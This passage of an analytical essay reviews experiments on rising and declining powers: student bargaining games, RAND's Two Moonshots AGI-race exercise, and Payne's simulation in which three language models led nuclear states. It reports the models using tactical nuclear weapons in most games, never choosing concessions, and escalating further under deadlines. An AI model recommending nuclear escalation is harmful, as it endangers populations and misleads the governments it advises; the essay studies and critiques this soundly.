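Letting players exchange messages before each round also reduced fighting, as did pairing them with the same partner throughout. In a further version, Abbink and colleagues raised the cost of fighting from 5 tokens each to 9, or 45% of everything at stake. Preventive wars then almost disappeared when the rising player's first offer was large enough. The bargaining models predict this result, which is the laboratory finding most relevant to nuclear powers.

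### Growth that both sides share

AI might change both the relative strength of two states and the total they have to divide. In *War and Peace*, Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025) tested this with 296 students who played a game inspired by the Thucydides Trap. Over 21 rounds, the rising player's relative strength grew from 20% to 80%. In every round, each player could accept an equal split of a sum of money or challenge it. A challenge destroyed 10% of the sum, cost the challenger another 1%, and divided the rest according to strength.

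The sum tripled over the game for some pairs, stayed constant for others and shrank to a third for the rest, but the total over all rounds was the same. Purely selfish players would have fought in 76% of rounds in every version. The actual rates were 58% when the sum grew, 68% when it stayed constant and 74% when it shrank. Only the shrinking version differed reliably from the growing one, so the experiment does not establish that growth is more peaceful than stagnation.

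Most of the difference came from the established player. In the eight rounds when it was strong enough to profit from a challenge, it challenged 78% of the time if the sum was shrinking and 55% if it was growing. This may be partly because the growing version had the least money in these early rounds. However, rising players who were equally strong late in the shrinking version challenged 86% of the time, when the sums were just as small but there was little future money left to protect.

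This seems to contradict Tingley, who found that a more valuable future led to more fighting. In Tingley's game, the winner of a fight gets every later prize, so a more valuable future makes victory worth more. In the game by Jiang and colleagues, a fight settles only one round and the opponent may retaliate in the next, so a more valuable future gives players a reason to keep the peace. Faster AI-driven growth could encourage war if leaders thought that winning would give them lasting control of the gains, or restraint if they thought that they would still have to live with a capable rival afterwards.

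The game by Jiang and colleagues is a poor test of whether parity is dangerous. It starts with an equal split between players of unequal strength, so when they are close to parity, the split matches their strength and neither gains from a challenge. In Organski's theory, the dominant state starts with the larger share, and the challenger complains that its own share has not kept up with its growing strength.

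A planned experiment more closely resembles the dispute over chip controls. The registration for *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War* (2026) describes a game in which trade makes both players richer but speeds up the rising player's gains, and the declining player can use sanctions to slow those gains. The experiment could help show whether a declining state is less likely to fight when it can impose sanctions.

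### Advising a president on a rival's AGI programme

RAND's Two Moonshots exercise simulated a crisis between the United States and China. Predd and colleagues describe six runs, in which participants played advisers to the American president and a facilitator played the national security adviser. The participants first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company announced that it had passed a threshold it considered AGI and asked the government for support.

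Participants often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw ways to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage. Participants who expected such an advantage took more seriously measures that might help American AI at the expense of stability with China. Their proposals were more aggressive and would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

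Participants also disagreed about whether the greater danger was falling behind China or AI threatening humanity. Those more worried about falling behind wanted to slow China down or speed up American progress, while those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing.

All the groups had the same scenario, so their disagreement came from how they interpreted it. That supports Mueller's argument that leaders will act on what they expect AGI to do. But it does not prove that belief in a first-mover advantage made anyone more aggressive, because participants held that belief before the exercise. Someone who already favoured a hard line on China might have been quicker to accept that the race was winner-takes-all. RAND could separate the effect of the belief from that of prior views on China by telling half of the groups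 that a lead would last for decades and the other half that China could copy the technology within six months.

The exercise also includes uncertainty about the shift in power, which most bargaining games leave out. Tingley's students knew exactly when and how far the odds would change, while the president's advisers had to decide whether a Chinese schedule was realistic and whether an American company was exaggerating to get help. The advisers disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently. Everyone advised the American side, so the exercise gives no evidence of how Chinese leaders would have read the same events or responded to the more aggressive options.

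### Language models as leaders of nuclear states

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against itself. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning across 329 turns. One of the two fictional states had better technology, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader inclined to take risks.

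On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Both models chose at the same time, and "accidents" occasionally replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one.

Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in between 64% and 86% of its games. After one side took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however small.

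Some scenarios involved a power transition, with one state rising and the other declining. Payne reports that in 100% of these games, models reasoned about windows of opportunity and about acting before the balance shifted. He concludes that the results validate the core predictions of power transition theory. The 21 games covered seven scenarios, so the 100% figure can describe only a few games.

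A more serious problem is that the models may have been repeating their instructions. Claude, playing the rising power, wrote that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again" and that it therefore had to press its advantage. Payne counts this kind of reasoning as support for the theory, but the idea came from the scenario. Later in the same game, which Claude played against itself, it referred to its "role as aggressor", so the instructions may have assigned it that role too.

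The instruction also fits the theory badly. In the bargaining models, a rising state gains by waiting, but telling it that its chance might not return gives it a reason to act now. If the state then attacks, this shows that the model playing it can act on a stated deadline, but not that rising powers behave this way.

The declining side's reasoning is closer to the theory. Claude, playing a declining power, argued that it must not look weak while other countries were watching. Yet language models are trained on a great deal of writing about international politics, including the Thucydides Trap, and a phrase such as "declining hegemon" could be enough to prompt the familiar argument. A better test would describe the shift only in numbers, remove the sentence about the opportunity, and run the same crisis with power rising, falling and constant. Preventive reasoning would be much stronger evidence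 if it appeared only when a state was about to weaken.

Payne's comparison of games with and without a deadline is more informative because it concerns what the models did. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against the other models but won 75% of those with a time limit. With a deadline, its typical peak escalation rose from about the level of nuclear posturing to that of a strategic nuclear threat. A deadline resembles a power shift because waiting worsens the losing side's position. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which could have caused part of the change.

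### Control, realism and stakes

| | Bargaining games | Two Moonshots | Payne's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Students | People acting as the president's advisers | Three language models |
| What researchers varied | Value of the future, odds, costs, promises, growth | Nothing, since all six runs used one scenario | Opponent, scenario and deadline |
| Setting | Abstract shares of money | An AGI race between real countries | A nuclear crisis between imaginary countries |
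| Cost of a bad decision | A few dollars | None | None |

The bargaining games add the most to the historical evidence about causes. Before 1914, Russia's growth, Germany's alliances and the fears of particular ministers changed together, and historians still disagree about which mattered. In Tingley's game, the two groups differed only in the likely length of the future, so that is the best explanation for the difference in refusals. Tingley reasonably argues that there is no clear reason why a longer future would affect political leaders in the opposite direction from students.

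These games are not a reason to expect the same rate of war between states. In several of them, about half of the declining players fought, whereas MacDonald and Parent found war in at most four of 18 great-power declines. Unlike some declining states, a student who refused an offer had no ally to call on and no distant commitment to give up. Abbink and colleagues also gave each player 5 tokens a round to cover possible losses, but a government has no such protection if it loses a nuclear war.

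Two Moonshots is closer to the decision a government would face. Participants in the exercise had to guess about a technology with no track record, much as documents from 1914 show ministers guessing at what a stronger Russia would do. They reached different recommendations from the same intelligence.

Payne's study is weakest as evidence about how human leaders behave. He cites earlier work in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, so models are doubtful stand-ins for people. The study matters more if governments use such models for advice, which Payne reports defence ministries are already exploring. A model that is cautious in an open-ended crisis but recommends nuclear escalation when time is short would be especially dangerous during a fast power transition, because that is when a government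 is most likely to believe it is running out of time.
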